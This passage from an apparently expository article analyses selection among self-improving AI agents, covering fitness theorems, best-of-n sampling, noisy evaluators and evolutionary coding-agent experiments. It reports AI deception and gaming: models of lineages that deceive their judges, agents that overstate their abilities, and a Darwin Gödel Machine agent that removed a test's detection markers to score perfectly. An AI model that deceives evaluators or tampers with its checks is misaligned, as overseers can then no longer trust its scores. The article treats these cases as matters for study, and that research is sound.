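Harris's interpretation of fitness also assumes that humans control which systems reproduce. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes how the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish such "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The theorems would hold for any fixed allocation rule, but fitness in an open ecosystem would also depend on which rivals were present.

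Researchers disagree about how close such an ecosystem is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* to the charge that they overstate the danger. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The principle supports acting early but provides no estimate of how close the ecosystem is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

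### Selection for deception

Harris also models programs that gain fitness by misleading their human judges. Each program has two traits, its genuine capability and its strategy for deceiving the judges, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Programs pass the traits to successors independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

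With locking and bounded fitness, selection drives both contributions to their highest reachable values. Because the two traits are independent, every combination of them is reachable, so the fittest program has the greatest capability and the most effective deception. Mean fitness converges to that program's fitness. Since fitness is the sum of the two contributions and neither can exceed its maximum, both must converge to their maximums.

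Suppose capability adds up to 1.0 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 0.5. A program that gets 0.8 from capability and the full 0.5 from deception has a fitness of 1.3, compared with 1.0 for an honest program with maximum capability. If the two start with equal shares and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive lineage is about 14 times as large as the honest one after ten generations. Average capability falls during this time, although the theorem implies that it will eventually reach its maximum.

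The long-run result depends heavily on capability and deception being independent. If a program had to divide its effort between solving problems and impressing its judges, it could not reach the maximum of both. Selection would then favour whichever mixture earned the most computing power, and capability might stay well below its maximum.

Harris suggests that if automated tests replaced human judgement, selection would no longer specifically favour programs that deceive people. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, a problem known as reward hacking.

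Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception would build up in this way. They expect developers to remove systems that show signs of deceit, much as dog breeders have removed aggressive animals. For natural selection to produce deceptive AI, each generation would have to become slightly more deceptive without provoking an effective response, and they see no compelling reason to expect this. They accept that an already selfish system that understood how humans were selecting it might hide its motives, but then something other than selection must have made it selfish.

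Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how often evaluators catch deception. In the example above, deception raises the fitness of a fully capable program from 1.0 to 1.5. If evaluators catch a third of deceptive programs in each generation and cut off all their computing power, the average fitness of such programs falls back to 1.0. Below that rate, selection favours deception despite the penalty. The threshold would be harder to reach if programs also evolved to avoid detection.

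*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies selection for deception with language-model agents. Two agents compete for a client's request, and each has a private profile of what it can do, so an agent may gain by overstating its abilities. The paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", summarizes the result. The researchers designed the competition to create incentives for deception, so the result supports Harris's conditional claim that deception spreads where it is rewarded. It is much weaker evidence that a developer's evaluations would reward deception.

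### Whether self-improving systems become alike

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, made a stronger claim about where self-improvement leads. He proposed that all systems trying to reach superintelligence by improving themselves will converge on the same software architecture, whatever their initial design. He calls this the "RSI Convergence Theory", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The argument is a thought experiment with three steps:

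1. If intelligence has an upper limit, several systems will eventually reach it, probably by different routes.
2. They can then improve only in speed, so they will try to make their source code as short as possible.
3. They will eventually find the shortest program with the maximum level of intelligence, and this program is the same for all of them.

Yampolskiy expects the systems to converge on something resembling AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes ideal decisions but needs more computation than any real computer could provide. He infers that they would then amount to a single decision-maker in control of everything.

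He adds that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems are specialised for different environments. The last exception could apply to many systems, since developers already train separate ones for tasks such as programming and image analysis.

The second step is doubtful even without these exceptions, because the shortest program is often not the fastest. A program that tries every possible solution can be very short yet take longer than the age of the universe to finish, while a faster one may need thousands of lines of specialised code. Yampolskiy himself describes a brute-force search through all possible programs that is optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. Systems optimising themselves for speed would therefore often make their code longer, and they could do this in many different ways.

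Harris's theorem also predicts convergence to a maximum, but it doesn't support Yampolskiy, because it concerns fitness values and very different programs can have the same fitness. Suppose two unrelated programs both reach f* and leave locked copies, one with 70% of the population and the other with 30%. Both lineages grow at the same rate, so the shares stay at 70% and 30% forever, and the population still contains two designs even though fitness has concentrated completely. Harris notes that the shares of different lineages need not settle, because two lines of programs can take turns in the lead while mean fitness converges.

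In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate one of the two designs. But two separate populations could end up with different designs, and Yampolskiy's claim requires them to end up with the same one.

Systems with equal fitness can differ in capability. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and concludes that any change to a general system improves it in some areas and worsens it in others. Developers who value both games equally may give the two systems the same computing power for their descendants. A population can therefore have almost no variance in fitness while its members differ greatly on any particular task.

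## What is gained by making more variants and keeping the best

Even a poor designer can produce a good successor by making many candidates and keeping the best one, a method called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates. The gain depends on the tail of the distribution the candidates come from and on whether anyone can tell which candidate is best.

### How the best of n depends on the tail

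The best of n variants usually lies near the level that one variant in n would exceed. If capability is normally distributed, this level rises slowly with n because variants become much rarer with each further standard deviation above the mean. The expected best of 100 variants is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 10,000 is about 3.9.

If capability follows a power law with an exponent of 2, making a hundred times as many variants raises the typical capability of the best one tenfold. The same increase raised mean fitness tenfold in Park and Krug's model.

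The three hypothetical populations from the first section all have a median score of 100, but their best variants have widely different scores. The table gives the median score of the best variant.

| Variants made | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 162 | 550 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 195 | 1,400 | 8,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 221 | 2,800 | 85,000 |

Going from 100 variants to a million raises the best score by little more than a third in the normal population, but a hundredfold in the power-law population.

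The gain also depends on whether the variants are made all at once or in rounds. Suppose the effects of edits are normally distributed around zero and children keep their parent's whole score. Making 10,000 variants in one round gains about 3.9 standard deviations, while 100 rounds of 100 variants, each starting from the best of the previous round, gain about 250. However, the rounds have to run one after another, and the calculation assumes that edits stay equally effective throughout. In Kingman's house-of-cards model, where children inherit nothing from their parent, the 100 rounds would do no better than the single round.

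### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

Lo and Zhao combine search with repeated rounds in a model of a population that has to adapt to a change in its environment. Each individual takes one of two actions. In each generation, only one of the actions succeeds, and only the individuals who took it reproduce, with m offspring each. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a share f of a lineage takes it, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

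p ln(mf) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − f))

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always took the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. Growth regret, Lo and Zhao's measure of maladaptation, is the growth that a lineage loses when f differs from p:

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Near the optimum, regret is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts regret to about a quarter.

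In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves optimally, with f at 0.6, and the rest are still at 0.4. The initial regret of the maladapted lineage, Δ, is 0.081, so it falls behind by about 8% per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed and the adapted lineage gradually replaces the other. When the adapted lineage is rare at first, this takes a long time, and if it is absent, the population can't adapt at all.
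- Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns. It closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap to the optimum in each generation and passes the improvement on.
- Under agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage first makes n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes a fraction λ of what remains.

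With λ at 10% and ρ at 50%, their simulations and formulas give the following speeds.

| Mechanism | Long-run fall in regret per generation | Generations until regret is 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 15% | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 19% | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 56% | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 73% | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 20 variants | 78% | 3.7 |

Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking holds in the long run if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% in the example. Only Lamarckian evolution's advantage over Darwinian evolution requires this condition. When λ is below this threshold, learning slows adaptation, because it improves the maladapted lineage enough to weaken selection against it but moves that lineage to the optimum only slowly. With λ at 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution.

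Agent-directed evolution ranks first partly because the model assumes that every variant moves towards the optimum. Even with one variant, and so no selection, the time falls from 22 generations to 6.2. Choosing the best of 20 saves only another 2.5 generations. In He's logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits did harm almost as often as they helped, so real agents can't count on progress from every attempt.

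### How many variants are worth making

In the most favourable case, ρ is 1 and a single variant can close almost the whole gap. If a variant closes a fraction U of the gap, the logarithm of the gap falls by −ln(1 − U). When U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this reduction follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The largest of n such reductions averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like ln n. Regret depends on the square of the gap, so keeping the best of n variants adds roughly 2 ln n to the rate at which the logarithm of regret falls. This gain has no limit, although each variant adds less than the one before.

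On harder problems, where ρ is below 1, the gain per generation is limited however many variants are made. If no variant can close more than half of the gap, for example, each generation can at most halve it. Measured by the reduction in the logarithm of the gap, one variant achieves on average 44% of the maximum gain, the best of ten achieves 88% and the best of a hundred achieves 99%.

When search costs money, the best number of variants is finite even in the favourable case. Lo and Zhao set the cost of learning at 1 per generation and the cost of each variant at c. The total cost of reaching a demanding target is then roughly proportional to

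(1 + cn) / (rate at which the logarithm of regret falls)

Another variant is worth making as long as it raises the rate by a larger percentage than it raises the cost per generation. With c at 0.05 and λ at 10%, the best number of variants is nine when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, search isn't worthwhile. Faster learning also reduces the need for search. With λ at 60%, the best number falls to seven when ρ is 1, two when ρ is 0.5 and one when ρ is 0.2.

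If the variants can run in parallel, making more of them need not lengthen a generation, so someone who cares only about speed should make as many as resources allow. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example.

The advice to search less on hard problems depends on what makes them hard. In this model, a hard problem allows only small steps. Many real problems are hard because most attempts fail completely and a rare one succeeds. Making many attempts can then be worthwhile.

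### Repeated attempts by language models

Language models provide a direct test because they choose words partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same problem can differ. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solves. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt each. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

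More attempts don't help when the chance of success is effectively zero. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many problems, however, the failure rate typically fell only as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to a heavy tail of very hard problems. For example, if a model solves a third of the problems with probability 50% per attempt, another third with probability 1%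 and the rest with probability 0.01%, almost all the problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts will be in the last group.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 17% | 37% | 55% | 70% | 88% |

Within each group of similarly hard problems, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Easier groups are solved before harder ones, so overall coverage rises by a similar amount with every tenfold increase in attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law, k^(−b), if the density of problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, only such a tail produces the power law. When attackers tried to make Llama 3 8B break its safety rules, the failure rate fell faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues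 explain by the lack of very hard prompts in the test.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law from the distribution of difficulty and uses it to relate coverage to the amount spent. The exponent, b, determines how many more attempts further progress takes. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts when b is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many when b is 0.1.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody knows which one. A test suite or proof checker can often identify the correct attempt, but otherwise the system has to choose. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a trained scoring model chose the answer, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at most.

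*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why voting stalls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer is almost certain to win the vote. Voting can therefore solve only the problems where the model's most common answer is correct. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

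### Why similar attempts count for less

The calculations for the best of n assume independent variants, but variants from one run often share a base model and most of their code. The shared part raises or lowers all their scores together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. If scores are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of r, the expected lead of the best over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the best of 10,000 variants is about 2.7 standard deviations ahead, the same as the best of about 190 independent ones. With r at 0.9, it is only about 1.2 ahead, the same as the best of five or six independent ones.

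*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) measured how similar language models' outputs are, using 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. The answers were compared using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Identical texts score 1, and random pairs of answers score 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

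Random pairs are a weak comparison because any two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Across 23 models and 13 languages, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between human answers to the same prompts. Switching models therefore adds more variety than asking the same model again.

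Average similarity is a poor guide to the tail of a distribution, where exceptional variants are found. When 15 models were asked for a metaphor about time in the 2026 reanalysis, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but 36 other comparisons also appeared. Changing the prompt also increased the variety. A search for unusual ideas may therefore succeed even when most outputs are alike.

Attempts with similar wording also don't necessarily succeed and fail together. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between them. In that sense, repeated attempts at one problem are close to independent. Yet the 256 attempts at a typical problem in their data were only as diverse as a set of about thirteen equally common answers, so the model was searching a narrow range.

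Using several models widens the range of variants, but less so as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

### Choosing by a noisy score

An experimenter who can't observe capability directly has to select variants by test score, which partly reflects luck. Suppose true capability and noise are both normally distributed with the same variance. The standard deviation of the scores is then √2, or 1.41, times that of true capability. The top scorer among 100 variants scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 standard deviations of true capability above the mean. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the variant's true capability is only about 1.8 of those standard deviations above the mean.

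If a fraction h of the variance in scores comes from real differences between variants, then on average the same fraction of the winner's apparent lead is real. In the logs from He, noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance in score changes, so about a fifth of the best edit's apparent lead would be noise.

Testing each variant more than once reduces the noise but leaves fewer tests for other variants. The following table shows how far the chosen variant's true capability is above the mean, in standard deviations of true capability, when the experimenter can run 100 tests in total and the noise in each test is independent.

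| Use of the 100 tests | Noise variance equal to true variance | Noise variance four times true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variants, one test each | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 50 variants, two tests each | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 25 variants, four tests each | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 variants, ten tests each | 1.47 | 1.30 |

With moderate noise, making a hundred variants is no better than making 25 and testing them properly. With heavy noise, it is clearly worse.

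Repeated tests help less when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between errors is c, the average of n tests is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/c. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this correction to language models that judge whether answers are correct. Ten ratings by the same model were worth only one to two independent ratings, so asking the same judge again removed little of its error.

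A panel of different judges did only slightly better than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

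Repeating the same test questions has a similar limit, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, depending on its difficulty. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), four attempts per question with Qwen2.5 base and mathematics models gave only as much information about the overall success rate as 2.0 to 3.1 independent attempts. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend spending a fixed testing budget on more questions instead of more attempts at each.

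The gain from making more variants also depends on the tail of the scoring noise. Suppose that capability is normally distributed but scoring errors follow a power law with an exponent of 2, perhaps because a few variants trigger a serious bug in the test. If the smallest error equals one standard deviation of capability, the largest error among 10,000 variants is typically about 120 standard deviations. The winner is then almost certainly the variant with the largest error, and its expected capability is close to average. Making more variants therefore raises the best score but hardly improves the variant chosen.

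### Searching for the wrong target

Noise would average out over enough independent tests, but a test that rewards the wrong behaviour would still do so however often someone repeated it. Lo and Zhao analyse this case by giving the evaluator in their agent-directed model a target that differs from the true optimum. They prove three results:

1. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more variants still speed it up. Judged by the evaluator, it makes steady progress.
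2. Its true growth regret doesn't fall to zero. It settles at the regret of the wrong target, however many variants the agent makes.
3. The population as a whole can still recover if it contains a lineage with the right behaviour, because reproduction depends on real outcomes and that lineage eventually takes over.

The recovery may be very slow, especially when the evaluator's error is small. Suppose that the true optimum is 0.6, the evaluator's target is 0.5, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves optimally. The lineage that follows the evaluator loses about 2% of growth per generation, and the better lineage takes roughly 450 generations to reach half of the population. If the target is 0.58, the loss is less than 0.1%, but reaching half takes about 11,000 generations.

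This correction is possible only if something other than the evaluator decides which systems reproduce. A developer who allocated computing power by the same flawed score would cut off the better lineage before it could spread. Lo and Zhao cite a real example of a flawed score from the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent got a perfect result on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test used to detect it.

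In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and identify the evaluator as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they cover. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that the strongest demonstrated improvements come with the most reliable evaluators. Nearly all the papers study systems with a fixed external standard. A system that also rewrote its own evaluator could change its target while it searched. Lo and Zhao's model does not cover this case, because its target never changes.

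## Experiments with populations of self-improving coding agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built small populations of agents that rewrite their own code. Their systems share a loop:

1. An archive stores the agents. At first it contains one simple agent.
2. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. A language model studies a task that the parent failed and proposes a change to the harness. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code.
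4. The system tests the resulting child on a benchmark.
5. If the child passes some basic checks, it joins the archive and can become a parent.

Editing a harness is a programming task, so an agent that becomes a better programmer might also become better at improving itself. Coding benchmarks are meant to measure both abilities.

The base model stays fixed, so these experiments show only how much more a given model can do with better prompts, tools and control code. A newer model can make as much difference. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 50% on SWE-bench. The starting agent in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 52% before any self-modification.

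### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with an agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The self-modification loop ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and produced one new agent per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents' code in both runs. It also powered the agents during SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them during Polyglot tests.

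An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. The rule therefore spreads attempts over many lineages, and every agent that has not reached a perfect score keeps some chance of reproducing.

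Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system without some of its parts.

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Initial agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

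The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and a version in which the initial agent made all the edits gained 19. The 11-point difference is the best evidence here that improved agents help to make further improvements. But the full system cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the other version, and more of its edits produced a working agent. Having more candidates could by itself explain part of the difference, since He found no sign that better agents made better edits.

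Capability was very unequal across the population. Zhang and colleagues found that only 51.3% of the children, about 41 of 80, could still edit code. The rest could not solve any coding task. The median child was therefore one of the weakest agents that still worked, and it scored far below the best agent's 50%.

Some of the apparent progress on Polyglot came from choosing the highest of many noisy scores or from fitting the tasks used for selection. The best agent scored 24 points higher than the initial one on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 16.5 points higher on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar best scores, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

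The SWE-bench harness also worked with other base models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness from the Polyglot run added only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

Researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. It changes the selection rule by estimating an agent's potential from the performance of its whole clade, or lineage, a measure called clade metaproductivity. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Huxley's notion of a clade. Harris's lineage exponent is also based on a program's descendants.

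*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 self-improving systems and related methods, explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to pick a clade. For each clade, the system draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given its test results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. If one clade has passed 30 of 60 tests and another has passed two of five, the second has the lower success rate but still gets the higher draw about a third of the time, because five tests leave so much uncertainty. As results accumulate, the system expands clearly worse clades less often.

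The system's designers also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true metaproductivity of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In practice, the true values are unknown, and the estimate for an agent without descendants can be based only on its own results.

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will score. It measures how well the agent repairs other people's software, but the quality of its descendants depends on how well it edits its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on agents that are better at the first task also being better at the second. A new tool may also help little until a later edit makes the agent use it properly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the lineage that led to the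 best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent. Always building on the highest scorer would have abandoned that lineage, and a version of the system that used this rule ended about ten points lower.

The 65% inheritance in He's logs need not conflict with this, because a parent's score predicts less about each later generation. If each generation keeps 65% of a lead, the great-grandchildren of a parent that is 10 points ahead will be only 2.7 points ahead on average. A single edit often has a larger effect than that.

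### Learning from other agents

In the two systems above, an agent learns from its own failures, whereas the system in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) selects several parents at once and lets them share their task records and past edits. Yan and colleagues relay its published results, which come from agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. After 60 variants, the best agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and number of variants. On Polyglot, the scores after 40 variants were 88.3% and 68.3%, respectively.

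Yan and colleagues' system, Population-Centered Evolution, extended the sharing to the whole population. When a parent has failed a task, a program tallies all earlier variants' results on it. A language model then compares the variants' records and code, writes an observation of up to 60 words, and lists up to three files to inspect. A second step checks whether the observation applies to the parent before proposing an edit.

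In one case, 17 variants had attempted the same SWE-bench task. Six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing and one had changed only the tests. Earlier edits that allowed more retries had not reliably fixed the empty submissions. The parent's code let it finish without checking whether it had produced a solution, so the new edit added this check and a limited number of repair attempts. The parent's own record would have shown one empty submission but not how common the problem was.

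Yan and colleagues compared the two systems under matched conditions. Both started from the same harness, used DeepSeek's V4 models and produced 20 variants in ten generations. The scores below are for the best agent from each system's main run, tested on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 225 Polyglot tasks.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 52.0% | 65.1% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 68.9% | 90.8% |
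| Population-Centered Evolution | 72.1% | 96.7% |

Population-Centered Evolution scored 3.2 points higher on SWE-bench and 5.9 points higher on Polyglot. It also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps.

The evidence that the new system's agent outperforms its rival is stronger on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On tasks that the search had not used, the new agent solved 160 of 165 on Polyglot, against 149 for its rival. On SWE-bench it solved 102 of 140, against 98, a difference that could easily be chance. On a further 60 SWE-bench tasks, which each agent attempted five times, the advantage was clearer, at 70.3% to 65.3%.

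Each system was also run only twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On both benchmarks, every run of Population-Centered Evolution found an agent with a higher search score than any run of Group-Evolving Agents did. If the systems were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in six on SWE-bench and one time in 20 on Polyglot.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the shared evidence in single runs on Polyglot. Every version given population-wide counts or comparisons had a best score of at least 95% by the third generation, while versions given only the parents' records, or a separate summary of each variant, were still at 80% to 85%. This suggests that comparing variants matters more than the amount of information.

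### How far the best agent is ahead

Yan and colleagues list the score of every variant in all ten runs. The table shows how many tasks the variants solved, out of the 60 used in the search. For comparison, the initial agent averaged 34 on SWE-bench and 43.4 on Polyglot in five repeated tests.

| Run | Weakest | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Group-Evolving Agents, run 1 | 19 | 39 | 43 |
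| SWE-bench, Group-Evolving Agents, run 2 | 13 | 32.5 | 41 |
| SWE-bench, Population-Centered Evolution, run 1 | 34 | 41 | 45 |
| SWE-bench, Population-Centered Evolution, run 2 | 29 | 40 | 45 |
| Polyglot, Group-Evolving Agents, run 1 | 41 | 47.5 | 54 |
| Polyglot, Group-Evolving Agents, run 2 | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| Polyglot, Group-Evolving Agents, run 3 | 36 | 40.5 | 49 |
| Polyglot, Population-Centered Evolution, run 1 | 34 | 48.5 | 60 |
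| Polyglot, Population-Centered Evolution, run 2 | 37 | 56 | 59 |
| Polyglot, Population-Centered Evolution, run 3 | 38 | 55.5 | 60 |

The best variant solved between 5% and 26% more tasks than the median one. On SWE-bench, scores spread further below the median than above it. In the first run of Group-Evolving Agents, the best variant solved four more tasks than the median and the weakest solved 20 fewer. The table omits two other variants, which the system stopped testing after they solved none of their first ten tasks.

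The scores in the first Polyglot run of Population-Centered Evolution instead formed two clusters. Twelve variants solved between 34 and 49 tasks, eight solved between 57 and 60, and none fell in between. Neither a bell curve nor a smooth heavy tail describes these scores well. One would expect this pattern if a few edits removed a common cause of failure and the variants without such an edit stayed near the initial level.

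Some of each leader's margin is likely to be luck. Yan and colleagues tested the best agent from each main run five more times.

| Main run | Median variant | Best variant when selected | Same variant in five new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Group-Evolving Agents | 65.0% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench, Population-Centered Evolution | 68.3% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Polyglot, Group-Evolving Agents | 79.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
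| Polyglot, Population-Centered Evolution | 80.8% | 100% | 96.0% |

On SWE-bench, the selected agents had been 6.7 points above the median, but in the new tests they averaged only one to two points above it. The agents in these populations, including the leaders, clustered closely around the average.

The leads of about 13 and 15 points on Polyglot were real. The percentage scale understates the larger lead because no agent can score above 100%. The best agent in Population-Centered Evolution left 4% of tasks unsolved, about a fifth as many as the median variant.

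### Where the winners came from

Few of the first edits improved the initial agent. Across the ten runs, only six of its 20 children scored above its average, whereas about half would have if the edits had no effect. On average, the 20 children scored 3.5 points below the initial agent on SWE-bench and 3.3 points below it on Polyglot.

Selection and later edits more than made up for this. Across all generations, 56 of 100 variants from Group-Evolving Agents and 84 of 100 from Population-Centered Evolution scored above the initial agent's average. That is easier than beating their parents, most of which were already improved agents.

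Several winning agents had mediocre ancestors. In the second Polyglot run of Population-Centered Evolution, the winning lineage solved 40 tasks, then 42, then 59. Both ancestors scored slightly below the initial agent's average, and another variant from the second ancestor's generation had already solved 56. In the third run, the winning lineage went from 41 to 43 to 60. The winning lineage in the second SWE-bench run of Group-Evolving Agents had an even worse start. Its ancestors scored 25, 27 and 28 before an edit raised the score to 39.

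The largest single improvements also started from ordinary agents. In the three Polyglot runs of Population-Centered Evolution, the largest gains were 17, 19 and 18 tasks, from parents that had solved 42, 37 and 41, all below the median at the time. Weaker parents have more room to improve, and some may have been unlucky when they were tested. But the largest gains in the corresponding runs of Group-Evolving Agents were only 6, 6 and 8 tasks, so room for improvement and luck can't fully explain the larger gains in Population-Centered Evolution.

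In nine of the ten runs, the best agent was at most four edits away from the initial one. In the tenth, the SWE-bench run with the bad start, it was eight edits away. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether gains would keep compounding over dozens of generations.

### How much of the population's coverage is chance

Different variants solve different tasks. Yan and colleagues define population coverage as the share of tasks that at least one variant solves. In the first SWE-bench run of Group-Evolving Agents, the best variant solved 43 of the 60 tasks and the population solved 52, a gap of 15 percentage points. They conclude that useful abilities are spread across the population and that no single agent has them all.

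| Average across runs | Best variant | Population coverage | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Group-Evolving Agents | 70.0% | 84.2% | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench, Population-Centered Evolution | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot, Group-Evolving Agents | 85.6% | 100% | 14.4 |
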